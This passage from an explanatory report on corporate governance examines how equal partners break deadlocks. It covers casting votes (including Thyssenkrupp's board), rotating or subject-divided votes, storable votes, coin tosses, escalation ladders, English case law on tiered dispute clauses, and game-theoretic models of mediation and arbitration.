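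The talks with Jindal stalled as well. S&P Global's *Thyssenkrupp and Jindal Steel pause talks regarding potential sale of stake* cites changed conditions, including progress in restructuring the unit. Thyssenkrupp had by then reached an agreement with IG Metall on the restructuring. According to trend's *Thyssenkrupp plant Börsengang der Stahl-Sparte* (2026), Lopez said in October 2026 that attempts to work with partners had failed, that a sale was ruled out for now, and that steel was the next unit the group would prepare for a spin-off. Haas (2026) reports in *Thyssenkrupp's largest shareholder nods to Steel spin-off* that the group's largest shareholder, a foundation with 21%, supports a spin-off in principle.

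The casting vote produced a decision within a day, but the company reversed it within a year and a half. Cheap imports, high energy costs and the rival offer also worked against the venture, and it might have failed even with labor's support. The casting vote could approve the sale, but it couldn't make employees cooperate with the new owner or the new owner talk to them.

### The value of an unused vote

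Chairs seem to use the casting vote rarely, but nobody can give a reliable figure, because supervisory boards meet in private and the press usually hears only about the most bitter disputes. In June 2025 Kerner announced that he would vote against extending Lopez's contract, and warned of massive resistance if the chair used the casting vote to force the extension through. Business Day's *Thyssenkrupp deputy chair to vote against CEO over 'fundamental mistrust'* describes such open opposition to a chief executive as rare in Germany, where companies rely on consensus between shareholders and unions.

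The vote can matter even when it is rarely used. The Constitutional Court reasoned that even when the two sides cooperate, the employees depend more on reaching an agreement, because they will lose if there isn't one. In *I.M.U.-Aufsichtsrätebefragung 2019/2020* (Sekanina and Bacinski, 2021), a clear majority of the supervisory board members surveyed said that the double vote considerably weakens the employees' position, above all as a threat. The survey's publisher, the Hans Böckler Foundation, is close to the unions, which have long wanted full parity. The answers are also opinions about influence, not measurements of it, though they fit what bargaining theory predicts.

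The budget example from the previous section shows why. Owner A's plan would earn A €5 million and B €3 million, while repeating last year's budget would earn A €2 million and B €4 million. Without a casting vote, A has to pay B €2 million for its consent. If A has a casting vote and can use it at no cost, A can pass the plan without paying B.

Using the vote usually causes conflict, such as a strike or a partner who stops helping. Suppose the conflict would cost A €2 million and B nothing. Forcing the plan through would then leave each with €3 million. If they agree instead and split the €2 million saved equally, A pays B €1 million and each ends up with €4 million. If the conflict would cost A €4 million, forcing the plan through would leave A with only €1 million, less than it earns from last year's budget. B can then safely ignore A's threat to use the vote, and the payment goes back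 up to €2 million.

A never uses the casting vote in these cases, yet having it is worth €2 million to A in the first, €1 million in the second and nothing in the third. How often chairs use the vote is therefore a poor measure of how much power it gives them. That power depends on how much damage the other side can do afterwards, and whether the holder would accept that damage. Russwurm's comment that he might use the vote again made the threat more believable, while Kerner's talk of strikes increased the damage to expect if he did.

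### The chair's paradox

A casting vote can also hurt the person who has it. In the example that voting theorists call the chair's paradox, three people choose among three options, x, y and z. Each has one vote, and the option with the most votes wins. If all three vote differently, the chair, A, decides. Each of them knows how the others rank the options:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
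|---|---|---|---|
| A (chair) | x | y | z |
| B | y | z | x |
| C | z | x | y |

If everyone votes for their first choice, each option gets one vote and A picks x. But B and C can predict this. A has no reason to vote for anything except x, because if B and C vote for the same option, A's vote makes no difference, and if they don't, whatever A votes for wins.

A is certain to vote for x, so x wins unless B and C both vote for the same alternative. C would never vote for y, its last choice, and loses nothing by voting for z. B can work this out too. Voting for y would split the votes three ways and let A pick x, B's worst result, so B votes for z. Option z then wins by two votes to one, and A, the chair, ends up with its last choice.

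A would do better if B had the casting vote because, by the same reasoning, A and C would then combine to elect x, which is A's first choice and B's last. A could also do better by publicly promising to vote for y, if the others believed the promise. B would then vote for y too, and A would get its second choice instead of its third. The casting vote hurts A because it makes A's vote so predictable that B and C have a reason to unite.

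This result requires at least three voters and three options. With only two options, nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less, and three people who all vote can't tie. With only two voters, the one without the casting vote has nobody to combine with, so the holder's choice wins whenever they disagree, however many options there are. A 50:50 company has two sides, and most deadlocks are about whether to approve a single proposal, so the paradox doesn't help the side without the casting vote.

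Holding half the seats matters more when the side with the casting vote is divided. Employee representatives on a German board could join with a few dissatisfied shareholder representatives to pass a proposal that most shareholders dislike. The Constitutional Court recognized this possibility but didn't think it gave the employees parity, since they would still need votes from the other side.

### Rules for the holder

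A casting vote doesn't give one side control if its holder has to follow a rule about how to use it. The best-known rule of this kind is Speaker Denison's rule, which John Evelyn Denison set out in 1867 as Speaker of the UK House of Commons. The Speaker votes only to break ties, and the rule is to vote for further discussion where possible. Where it isn't possible, the Speaker votes against the proposal, because an important decision should have a real majority behind it. If the tie is over an amendment to a bill, the Speaker votes to leave the bill as it stands.

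A Speaker would therefore vote for a bill at its second reading, so that the House could keep debating it, but against it at its third reading, the last vote in the Commons on the bill as a whole. In April 2019 members split 310–310 over whether to hold another round of votes on alternatives to the government's Brexit deal. Speaker John Bercow voted no, explaining that it wasn't the Speaker's job to create a majority that didn't exist.

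The rule turns the casting vote into a default outcome. Members know before they vote how a tie will end, and the Speaker's former party hardly matters. On final decisions, the rule favors whoever prefers the status quo. In a company whose budget has expired, the rule would also need to define the status quo.

The rule stays in force because Speakers give up their party when they take the job, and by custom members of every party expect them to be neutral. The US vice president has a similar power but no custom of neutrality. Kamala Harris cast a record 33 tie-breaking votes in four years, in support of her own party's nominees and bills. The chair of a German supervisory board is more like the vice president, because the shareholders can elect the chair alone. Two owners who wanted something closer to the Speaker's rule would have to write it into their contract. They could, for instance,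 let the chair use the casting vote to renew last year's budget but not to approve a new plant.

A duty to look for agreement first is a weaker restraint. When Thyssen and Krupp merged, a 1998 agreement with IG Metall and the works councils set up a committee of the chair, one shareholder representative and one employee representative. The committee was meant to find a consensus whenever the two sides of the supervisory board disagreed, according to Eurofound's *Court sets stricter limits on coal, iron and steel co-determination* (1999). But the agreement also confirmed that the 1976 Act would apply to the merged company, so its chair kept the casting vote that Russwurm used 26 years later.

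## Casting votes that rotate, are divided, are rationed or are drawn by lot

A side that holds the casting vote at every meeting and on every subject has control. Partners who want to break ties without letting the same side win them all can take turns holding the vote, give each side the final say on different subjects, limit how many ties each side can win, or toss a coin.

### Taking turns

The simplest arrangement lets each side appoint the chair in alternate years. Small (2025), in *Joint Ventures In The Clean Energy Sector*, suggests this to partners who worry that a casting vote would in effect give the other side a majority.

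Ankura describes a Middle Eastern chemical venture whose owners take turns appointing the chair for a year. The chair has a casting vote on certain mid-level financial decisions, including operating budget changes of 5% to 10% and capital projects worth $1 million to $3 million. These limits stop either owner from using its year to force through a major investment.

When the casting vote rotates each year, both owners know whose turn it is and can time their proposals. An owner that wants a $2 million project can wait until its own year to propose it.

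How much this matters depends on whether the next chair can reverse the decision. In the earlier budget example, A's plan would earn A €5 million and B €3 million, while last year's budget would earn A €2 million and B €4 million. If the decision affected only one year's spending, A could raise the budget in its years and B could cut it in its own, and each would earn an average of €3.5 million a year. But A wants the money for a new plant, which B can't easily undo when its turn comes, so A has to wait at most a year to get what it wants.

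For irreversible decisions, rotation favors whoever wants to act, since a chair who opposes a proposal can only delay it. Each owner may use its year to pass projects that cost the other more than they bring in. An owner could also get around a $3 million limit by presenting a $6 million project as two smaller ones, unless the limit also applies to the year's total.

### Dividing the subjects

Partners can instead give each side the final say on the subjects it knows best or has most at stake in. The Germany chapter of *Joint Ventures 2025* (Gerling, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) lists a casting vote in "narrowly defined areas" among the usual remedies for deadlock. In a Chinese car venture that Ankura describes, the European partner controlled the sales committee, which chose and managed the dealers, so that it could protect its brand.

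Most of the drug-development contracts in Bartkus's review also divide the final say by subject. Contracts of this kind commonly limit that power. For instance, the partner who holds it can't use it to amend the contract or to make the other partner do work or pay costs that it never agreed to.

Raízen, a Brazilian venture between Shell and the sugar and ethanol producer Cosan, looks like a clear case of votes divided by subject. The partners had equal economic interests, but Shell held 51% of the votes in the fuel distribution company and Cosan held 51% in the sugar and ethanol company. Ankura presents this as a way to make decisions more efficient.

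Cosan's 51% of the votes in Raízen, its sugar and ethanol joint venture with Shell, gave it much less power than it seems to. Under Raízen's *Shareholders' Agreement* (2011), the partners equally split the common shares, which carried 98% of the votes, and Cosan also held special shares with the other 2%. But shareholders could vote on a matter only if holders of 60% of the votes attended, so Cosan couldn't act without Shell. A long list of major decisions needed 75%.

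The board gave Cosan no advantage either. Each partner named three of the six directors, the listed decisions needed four or five votes, and the chair had no casting vote. If the board deadlocked, any director could refer the matter to two senior executives, one from each partner. If the two disagreed, "the status quo shall prevail". The European Commission's clearance decision, *Case No COMP/M.5846* (2011), also describes the venture's governance as 50:50, with each partner able to veto the budget, the business plan and senior appointments.

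Cosan and Shell divided the choice of managers by subject. Cosan nominated two candidates to run the sugar and ethanol business, Shell nominated two to run fuel distribution, and the chief executive picked one from each pair. Directors could reject the choice only on grounds such as poor qualifications or an inability to put the venture first. Each partner therefore strongly influenced the daily running of the business it knew best, while both kept their vetoes over major decisions.

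A new chief executive was chosen differently. Each partner proposed two candidates and could veto the other's on similar grounds, until at least two were acceptable to both. The chair, initially Cosan's controlling shareholder, then picked one, and both partners had to make their directors approve the choice. This let the chair break a tie, but only in favor of someone Shell had already accepted.

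The partners later gave up the 51% arrangement and cancelled or converted the special shares in a reorganization reflected in an amendment of May 2021, according to Law Insider's *Eighth Amendment*. Raízen has since run into financial trouble, and in October 2026 its shareholders approved a plan to restructure R$61.4 billion of debt, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Acionistas da Raízen aprovam plano de recuperação extrajudicial, diz agência* (2026). The Rio Times' *Raizen Holders Clear Way for US$7.3B Raise* (2026) reports that they also approved a split into two listed companies. Petronotícias' *GRANDE ADESÃO DOS CREDORES GARANTE A RECUPERAÇÃO EXTRAJUDICIAL DA RAÍZEN* says that one will sell fuel and the other will produce energy, so the company will divide along much the same line as the old votes. These events don't show whether the voting structure worked, since a company can take on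 too much debt under any voting rule.

The main weakness of dividing the final say by subject is that partners can disagree about which subject a matter belongs to. If one partner decides about ethanol and the other about filling stations, both can claim the right to set the price at which the filling stations buy the ethanol, and whoever classifies the question determines which partner sets the price.

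One solution is to let an outsider do the classifying. Ankura describes a 50:50 aerospace and defense venture whose partners had argued over its scope. They added an independent director who alone decided whether a business opportunity fell within that scope and had no other vote. Partners who divide the final say by subject could have such a director decide which subject a disputed matter belongs to. The contract could also require both partners' consent for anything that falls under two subjects, but this brings back the risk of deadlock where the businesses depend on each other most.

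A fixed division can also become unfair. If the ethanol business grows to ten times the size of the filling stations, the partner with the final say over ethanol will have most of the power.

### Rationing the wins

Dividing the subjects requires the partners to know in advance what each will care about, whereas storable votes let them decide as they go. In *Storable Votes*, Casella proposes giving each voter a stock of votes to use freely across a series of decisions. The side that casts more votes on a proposal wins, but votes cast on one proposal can't be used on another, so each side has a reason to save votes for what matters most to it. Casella designed the system to let minorities win occasionally, but between two equal sides it lets the one that cares more about a matter win.

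In the following example, A and B disagree about four decisions and have six votes each. The values are what each would gain, in millions of euros, by getting its own way.

| Decision | Value to A | Value to B | A's votes | B's votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plant | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | A |
| New supplier | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Finance chief | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | B |
| Dividend | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | B |

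A gains €8 million and B gains €7 million. Their total of €15 million is the highest possible, because each decision goes to the side that values it more. If A had a casting vote on everything, A would gain €10 million and B nothing. Tossing a coin for each decision would give them €5 million each on average.

Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2009), in *A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict*, tested whether people can use a budget like this well. They ran nine sessions at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, each with 18 students and 50 rounds. In every round a computer paired the students randomly and anonymously. Each student had six votes to divide among two, three or six issues, depending on the session, and paired students wanted opposite outcomes on every issue.

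The computer assigned each student a value for every issue, and each student's values added up to €6. Students knew their own values but not their opponent's. Whoever put more votes on an issue earned their own value for it, and in a tie each student earned half of theirs, the average result of a coin toss. Tossing a coin for every issue would therefore have earned each student €3 a round on average. The table shows how much of the possible improvement on €3 the students achieved.

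| Issues | Average earnings | Highest possible average | Share of possible gain achieved | Share predicted by theory | Share from honest ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €3.70 | €3.88 | 80% | 81% | 74% |
| 3 | €3.91 | €4.05 | 87% | 97% | 84% |
| 6 | €3.83 | €3.92 | 90% | 98% | 93% |

With two issues, the best strategy is to put all six votes on the more valuable one. Students did so in 40% of cases in the first round and in almost 90% in the last. With three issues, no more than 48% of students found the theoretically best strategy in any round, and with six issues no more than 67% did. They still earned nearly as much as theory predicts because they gave a more valued issue fewer votes than a less valued one in only 4% of cases. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer calculate that students who avoided that mistake but otherwise voted at random would have achieved 71% to 75% of the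 possible gain.

The last column of the table shows how a simpler rule would have done if everyone had ranked the issues honestly. Under this rule, both sides rank the issues and each issue goes to the side that ranks it higher. With six issues, it would have done slightly better than the students' actual votes. Partners may also find a ranking easier to use.

Casella had earlier tested storable votes with proposals that came up one at a time, when voters didn't yet know how much they would care about later ones. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey also found results close to the theoretical prediction, even though people didn't follow the theoretically best strategies.

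*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used students' answers about elections at Columbia University in 2006 to estimate what would have happened if each student had received one bonus vote. When the minority felt particularly strongly, it would have had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest. When it won, there would have been an 85% to 95% chance that students as a whole were better off. These estimates are for large groups with a majority and a minority, so they are weaker evidence about two equal partners than the Barcelona experiment is.

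### Linking many decisions

Each side's claims that a matter is important could also be rationed. A side that can make this claim whenever it likes will make it every time, so the claim will carry no information. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) let each side make a claim only as often as it is likely to be true.

For example, two owners might expect to disagree about 20 decisions over a year, and both know that each of them will feel strongly about five. Each may then call exactly five decisions important. If only one owner calls a decision important, that owner wins it. If both do, or neither does, they toss a coin. An owner who calls a minor decision important has one fewer claim to use on a decision that really is.

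If an important decision is worth €6 million to an owner and a minor one €2 million, tossing a coin for all 20 would earn each owner €30 million on average. With the quota, each would average €37.5 million, a quarter more, if the two owners' important decisions fall independently of each other. Of that, €22.5 million would come from decisions that only that owner considers important, €3.75 million from decisions both consider important and €11.25 million from decisions neither considers important.

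An owner might feel strongly about seven of the 20 decisions and have to treat two of them as minor. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that such losses become negligible over a large number of independent, similar decisions, but two owners who make three large decisions a year can't rely on their losses averaging out. According to Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer, an experiment by Dirk Engelmann and Veronika Grimm found that limiting strong claims captured nearly all the possible gains. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer nevertheless criticize the method as complex and too dependent on knowing how often people feel strongly.

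### How partners can game a ration

Students in the Barcelona experiment faced a new opponent every round, so they couldn't learn an opponent's habits as business partners can. In the example with four decisions, if B correctly guesses that A will cast four votes for the plant and two for the supplier, B can cast three votes on the supplier, one on the finance chief and two on the dividend. B then wins all three and gains €9 million instead of €7 million, while A's gain falls from €8 million to €5 million. A can respond by voting less predictably, but then the votes reflect less closely what each side cares about.

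The students also couldn't choose the issues. A partner that can add to the agenda could propose something it doesn't want but the other side would hate, such as closing the other side's favorite factory. The other side would have to spend votes to stop it and would have fewer left for other issues. If the votes have to last a year, a partner can also save its own until the other side has run out. Partners can reduce these risks by agreeing on the agenda before they allocate any votes, and by keeping a mutual veto over decisions that neither could accept losing.

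Partners who can negotiate may not need a vote budget. A and B could agree that A gets its way on the plant and the supplier and B gets its way on the other two decisions, which is the result their votes produced. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer left the comparison between vote budgets and free negotiation to later research. A vote budget seems most useful when talks have failed, or when each side hides its priorities because it fears the other will exploit them.

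### Tossing a coin

A fair coin gives both sides the same chance, regardless of who chairs the meeting or made the proposal. Virginia settled a tied election to its House of Delegates by lot in January 2018, after each candidate had received 11,608 votes. An official drew the Republican's name from a bowl, which gave the Republicans a 51–49 majority. The draw was fair to both candidates, but it left control of the chamber to chance.

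Two sides of similar strength have good reason to accept a coin toss, because fighting would use up resources on both sides. *Resolving Conflict by a Random Device* models a fight over a prize that the two sides can't divide. Either side can spend resources to improve its chances of winning, but they can agree beforehand to toss a coin instead.

In a standard version of such a contest, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If the prize is worth €8 million and the sides are equally strong, each does best by spending €2 million. Each then has an even chance of winning and gains €2 million on average after costs. Both prefer a coin toss, which costs nothing and gives each side €4 million on average.

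If each euro A spends is as effective as three of B's, both spend €1.5 million and A wins three times out of four. A gains €4.5 million on average, more than it would expect from a coin toss, so it will refuse the toss. In this version, A prefers to fight once its spending is about 2.4 times as effective as B's. Partners should therefore agree on a coin toss when they sign the contract, before either knows who will be stronger in a dispute. The loser also has to accept the result. The model in *Parity Promotes Peace* assumes that both sides can commit to this, and an enforceable contract would make that possible.

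Coin tosses also affect negotiations. In the budget example, a toss between A's plan and last year's budget would earn each owner €3.5 million on average, or €7 million together. The plan would earn them €8 million together, so they do better by agreeing on it. If they split the extra €1 million equally, A pays B €1 million and each ends up with €4 million. A's payment is halfway between the €2 million it pays when last year's budget carries over and the zero it pays when it can use a casting vote at no cost.

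But A can do better by making an extreme proposal. If A replaces its plan with one that earns it €6 million and B nothing, it still has an even chance of winning the toss, which is now worth €4 million to A and €2 million to B. Both would gain by returning to the original plan, and if they split that gain equally, A ends up with €5 million and B with €3 million. A gets its original plan without paying B anything, just as it would with a casting vote.

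B can make an extreme proposal too, and if the talks then fail, a coin toss will decide between two plans that are both bad for the company. A moderate proposal is no more likely to win the toss than an extreme one, whereas an arbitrator in final-offer arbitration can choose the more reasonable of the two.

A plan that would ruin the company also has the same chance in a coin toss as one that would save it. A partner with a poor proposal has a reason to force a tie, because the proposal would certainly fail under a mutual veto but has an even chance in a toss. If the partner can bring the proposal back after each defeat, it has a 97% chance of passing within five tosses. A contract that uses a coin toss therefore needs a rule against proposing the same thing again.

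## Escalation and mediation

Escalation to more senior people and mediation by a neutral person end a dispute only if the two sides agree. Contracts therefore often follow them with a device that guarantees a decision even if neither side changes its mind, such as a coin toss.

### How an escalation ladder works

In a 50:50 venture, a ladder might look like this:

| Step | Who tries to agree | Time limit |
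|---|---|---|
| 1 | The venture's two managing directors | 14 days |
| 2 | The board | 30 days |
| 3 | The owners' chief executives | 30 days |
| 4 | The chief executives, with a mediator | 30 days |
| 5 | Nobody: a ruling, a buyout or a default outcome ends the dispute | None |

The first time limit comes from Scherer's model contract, and the others are illustrative. If every step takes its full time, the last begins after 104 days.

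Some escalation ladders set deadlines in meetings instead of days. In the Kuwait chapter of *Joint Ventures 2025*, Ghanem, Obeid and Ata describe an agreement under which a dispute that is unresolved after three scheduled board meetings goes to a neutral director. If that director doesn't decide in time, or if the partners dispute the scope or enforceability of the decision, the matter can go to arbitration. A board that meets every three months would take at least six months to hold three meetings.

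Equal owners have no common boss who can settle their disagreement, unlike most pairs of managers in the same company. Their chief executives hold the same vetoes as the managers below them, so each step of escalation can end in another tie.

Senior people may be able to settle a dispute that their subordinates could not. According to Small, those who stayed out of the politics of a dispute are often better placed to make a pragmatic decision. Lawyers informally call a provision for referring disputes to senior people a "gin and tonic" clause.

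Senior people also have more to trade. In the budget example from earlier sections, A's plan for a new plant would earn A €5 million and B €3 million, while last year's budget would earn A €2 million and B €4 million. B's manager in the venture may only have the authority to accept or reject the plant. B's chief executive can accept it in exchange for a €2 million discount on something B buys from A outside the venture.

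Chief executives know less about the details of a dispute than the managers involved, and they depend on those managers for briefings. They are also busy, so a dispute may wait weeks for a meeting. If managers expect their bosses to split the difference, they have a reason to take extreme positions and send every disagreement upward. A contract can discourage this by requiring them to first write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree.

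### Germany's ladder for appointing executives

The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees*, the 1976 law behind the casting vote at Thyssenkrupp, contains a complete ladder. Section 31 sets out how a supervisory board appoints the company's top managers. On a board of 20, with ten members from each side, it works as follows:

| Step | Votes needed | Votes the shareholders' side needs from the employees' side |
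|---|---|---|
| First vote | 14 | 4 |
| Second vote, after a committee's proposal | 11 | 1 |
| Third vote, with the chair's casting vote | 11 | 0 |

The committee has one month from the first vote to propose a candidate. Its four members are the chair, the vice-chair, and one more representative from each side. The board sets it up right after electing its chair, before anyone knows which appointments will be disputed. An evenly split committee can also disagree, but board members can still suggest candidates other than the one it proposes.

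The second and third votes require a majority of all the board's members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If one of the ten shareholder representatives abstains in the third vote, the other nine votes and the chair's casting vote total ten, one short of the eleven needed. The board follows the same three steps to remove a manager.

Everyone knows from the start that the shareholders' side can win the third vote if it stays united, so the employees' side can't hold out for a candidate the shareholders dislike. It can only delay the appointment, which gives it some leverage if the shareholders want to fill the job quickly.

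In the budget example, suppose A has a casting vote but can use it only after a three-month escalation ladder, and the wait would cost A €600,000 and B nothing. If A waited, it would get €4.4 million and B would get €3 million. Agreeing immediately would save €600,000, and if they split this equally, A would pay B €300,000 for its early consent. If the same ladder ended with last year's budget carrying over, A would have to pay €2 million. The meetings and deadlines are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the last step.

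An escalation process that ends in one side's casting vote still leaves that side with sole control. The earlier steps give the other side a chance to persuade and a little bargaining power. But if delay hurts the other side more, these steps may even reduce its bargaining power, because it will make concessions to avoid them.

### When courts enforce the steps

If one partner tries to skip the talks and go straight to arbitration or court, the other can object only if the talks are a condition precedent, a step the parties must complete first. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to enforce a bare agreement to negotiate.

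The High Court distinguished that case in *Emirates Trading Agency LLC v Prime Mineral Exports Private Ltd* (2014). An iron ore buyer failed to take shipments it had agreed to buy, and the seller claimed about $45 million. Their contract required them to try "friendly discussion" first and allowed arbitration if they found no solution for four continuous weeks. The buyer argued that the arbitrators had no power to hear the claim because the parties hadn't talked continuously for four weeks.

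According to a summary of the case by the law firm Fenwick Elliott, the judge held that courts can enforce a duty to negotiate if it has a time limit. Businesses expect courts to uphold what they freely agreed, and talks may save them an expensive arbitration. But the judge read the four weeks as a minimum wait before arbitration, not as four weeks of uninterrupted talks. The parties had talked from December to March, so the arbitration could go ahead.

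Mediation clauses have to be more detailed because they involve a third person. In *Ropa v Kharis Solutions*, decided in February 2026, the dispute arose from two joint venture agreements for a care and nursing home business. They provided for "friendly consultation", said that remaining issues "may be submitted to mediation", and sent whatever was left to arbitration. The investor, Ropa, wanted to arbitrate, and Kharis argued that mediation had to come first. Hogan Lovells' *English court requires parties to arbitrate where tiered dispute resolution clause* sets out the three requirements that the court applied:

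- The parties must be able to complete the process without making any further agreement.
- The contract must define how they choose and pay the neutral person.
- It must set out the process, or at least a model of it, in enough detail.

Greenberg Traurig's *Recent Court Decisions in England and Wales* explains that the clause failed because Ropa and Kharis would still have had to agree on who would pay, and on a mediator or who would appoint one. The court ordered arbitration. It took the three requirements from a 2007 decision, so the case didn't change the law, but it shows that a common type of joint venture clause may not bind anyone to mediate. Fenwick Elliott's *Ohpen Operations UK Ltd v Invesco Fund Managers Ltd* reports that the judge in that case also required the contract to state clearly that the step is a condition of going to court or arbitration.

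A party that skips a step doesn't usually lose its claim, even when the step is binding. In *Kajima v Children's Ark* (2023), a dispute over a children's hospital in Brighton, the Court of Appeal found the contract's dispute procedure too uncertain to enforce. Had the procedure been valid, the right response would have been to pause the case rather than dismiss it, according to Keating Chambers' *Kajima Construction Europe (UK) Ltd v Children's Ark Partnership Ltd* (2023). CMS's *Tiered dispute resolution clauses and limitation periods* warns that a court may still dismiss a claim if the claimant skipped the steps unreasonably.

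English courts have also become more willing to order mediation. In *Churchill v Merthyr Tydfil* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that a court can order the parties to try to settle outside court, and in a 2024 case the High Court ordered an unwilling party to mediate. The vagueness of a mediation clause therefore matters less once a claim is in court.

These decisions all concern legal claims, such as claims for unpaid money. If two owners disagree about whether to build a plant, often neither has broken the contract, so there is no claim for a court to pause. The ladder therefore has to move to the next step automatically when the time runs out, whether or not both sides took part. An owner who refuses to attend then loses a chance to persuade the other but can't stop the process.

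### How a mediator can help by hiding information

A facilitator helps the parties talk to each other, for example by chairing their meetings. A mediator can also meet each side in private, keep what it says confidential and recommend a settlement, which either side may reject. An arbitrator makes a decision that binds both sides.

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) compares direct talks, mediation and arbitration when one side has information that the other needs. A decision-maker chooses an action *y*. The decision-maker's ideal action is θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the informed party knows θ, and it prefers the higher action θ + *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal. The parties can't pay each other.

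For example, suppose owner A sets the budget for a project. The best budget for A is between €0 and €12 million, but only B's engineers know the exact figure. B always wants to spend €3 million more than that, so *b* is a quarter of the range.

B could tell A whether A's best budget is below or above €2 million. If A believed B, it would spend the average of the range B named, €1 million or €7 million. But if A's best budget were €1.5 million, B would want €4.5 million, which is closer to €7 million, so B would say "above". Other dividing lines fail in the same way. A therefore ignores B's message and spends €6 million, the average of the whole range.

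A mediator can do better by sometimes hiding what B reports. If B reports a figure below €2 million, the mediator recommends €3 million. If B reports a higher figure, the mediator recommends €7 million nine times out of ten and €3 million otherwise.

B now has no reason to lie. If the best budget for A is below €2 million, B wants less than €5 million, which is closer to €3 million than to €7 million. A also has no reason to disobey. When A hears "€3 million", there is a two-thirds chance that the best budget is below €2 million, where it averages €1 million, and a one-third chance that it is higher, where it averages €7 million. The weighted average is €3 million.

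The best arbitration rule is simpler and gives B whatever budget it asks for, up to €9 million. The table shows each side's average squared error, in millions of euros squared.

| Procedure | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|
| One direct message | 12 | 21 |
| Best mediation | 9 | 18 |
| Best arbitration | 6 | 6 |

Arbitration does best because it prevents A from exploiting what it learns from B's request. If B asks for €5 million, A can work out that the best budget for itself is €2 million, and would cut the amount if it could. B knows that A is bound to pay, so B can ask for what it really wants.

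The value of a mediator depends on how far apart the two sides are. Goltsman and colleagues prove that when *b* is at most 1/8, or €1.5 million in the example, two rounds of direct talks can do as well as the best mediator. When *b* is between 1/8 and 1/2, no fixed number of rounds can match the mediator. For *b* up to 1/2, the decision-maker's average error with the best mediator is *b*(1 − *b*)/3. Above 1/2, or €6 million, even an arbitrator can only fix the budget in advance.

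A single message is less reliable than two rounds of talks. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) shows that when the adviser's bias, *b*, is between 0 and 1/2, a single message matches the best mediation only at isolated values of *b*, such as 1/8 and 1/18.

This model fits a partner who has the final say on a subject but depends on the other's knowledge. It doesn't describe a mutual veto, because A can set the budget alone.

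### When a mediator does as well as an arbitrator

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a dispute in which neither side knows how strong the other is, and either can reject a settlement and fight. The paper is about war, but the same reasoning applies to a lawsuit or a hostile break-up.

Suppose two owners have to divide a business worth €10 million, and a fight would reduce its value to €7 million. Each owner has an even chance of being strong, for example because it can afford a long lawsuit. A strong owner who fights a weak one gets the whole €7 million, and owners of equal strength get €3.5 million each. A strong owner therefore expects €5.25 million from fighting and will refuse an equal split of €5 million each unless it learns more about the other side.

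The table applies the model's formulas to this example, with amounts in millions of euros. The column for direct talks shows the best result if both owners tell the truth.

| Owners | Arbitrator | Mediator | Direct talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| One strong, one weak | 6.25 and 3.75 | 7 and 3 (62.5%), or 5 and 5 (37.5%) | 7 and 3 |
| Both strong | 5 and 5 (50%), or a fight | 5 and 5 (50%), or a fight | 5 and 5 (20%), or a fight |
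| Overall chance of a fight | 12.5% | 12.5% | 20% |

If two owners who claimed to be strong could always settle for €5 million each, every weak owner would claim to be strong. To discourage this, the mediator has to walk away from some disputes it could have settled and let the owners fight.

An arbitrator can make a strong owner accept €6.25 million in a dispute with a weak one, but a mediator can't, because a strong owner who knows that the other is weak can get €7 million by fighting. The mediator instead proposes €7 million for the strong owner and €3 million for the weak one in some of these disputes, and €5 million each in the others. A strong owner offered an equal split doesn't know whether the other owner is weak (a 3 in 7 chance) or strong (4 in 7), so fighting would earn it €5 million on average, no more than accepting. Over all its disputes with weak owners, the strong owner averages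 €6.25 million, the same as it would get from the arbitrator.

Owners who talk directly can't create this uncertainty. A weak owner who admits weakness gets only €3 million from a strong one, so it is more tempted to lie, and only a greater risk of a fight can deter it.

Hörner and colleagues prove that the best mediator is as effective as the best arbitrator throughout their model. Mediation isn't always better than direct talks, however. Let *q* be the chance that a side is strong, *s* the fraction of the value that survives a fight, and *p* the strong side's share of what is left when it fights a weak one. They define

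λ = *q*/(1 − *q*) and γ = (*ps* − 1/2)/(1/2 − *s*/2)

λ measures how common strong sides are, and γ measures what a strong side gains by fighting a weak one relative to what it loses by fighting another strong one. If λ is at least γ, both sides accept an equal split without help. If λ is between γ/2 and γ, as in the example, where λ is 1 and γ is 4/3, a mediator prevents more fights than direct talks do. If λ is at most γ/2, a mediator helps only when γ is below 1, meaning that fighting is very damaging.

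These results also require a neutral mediator who keeps secrets and can commit to giving up on a settlement. Without that commitment, mediation may be no better than direct talks. Fey and Ramsay found that mediation had no advantage when each side's secret was its own cost of fighting, which doesn't affect what the other side would win.

Arbitration does better than mediation in the 2009 model but not in the 2015 model. In the 2009 model, an arbitrator can stop the decision-maker from using B's information against B, and a mediator has no equivalent power. In the 2015 model, a strong side cares only about its average result, and a mediator can match the arbitrator's average by varying its proposals.

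### Testing the theory with people

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, had pairs of people play a version of the 2015 model. Some sent messages about their strength directly to each other. Others sent them to a computer that followed the theoretically best mediation rule, and everyone knew the rule. People were more honest with the computer, especially about being weak, but they didn't settle more often.

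The best rule works only if almost nobody lies. In the example, a strong owner who hears "5 and 5" expects exactly €5 million from fighting. If a few weak owners claim to be strong, the strong owner's opponent is weak more often than the rule assumes, so fighting becomes the better choice. Casella and colleagues also found that many of the participants' mistakes cost them little individually but caused many more fights.

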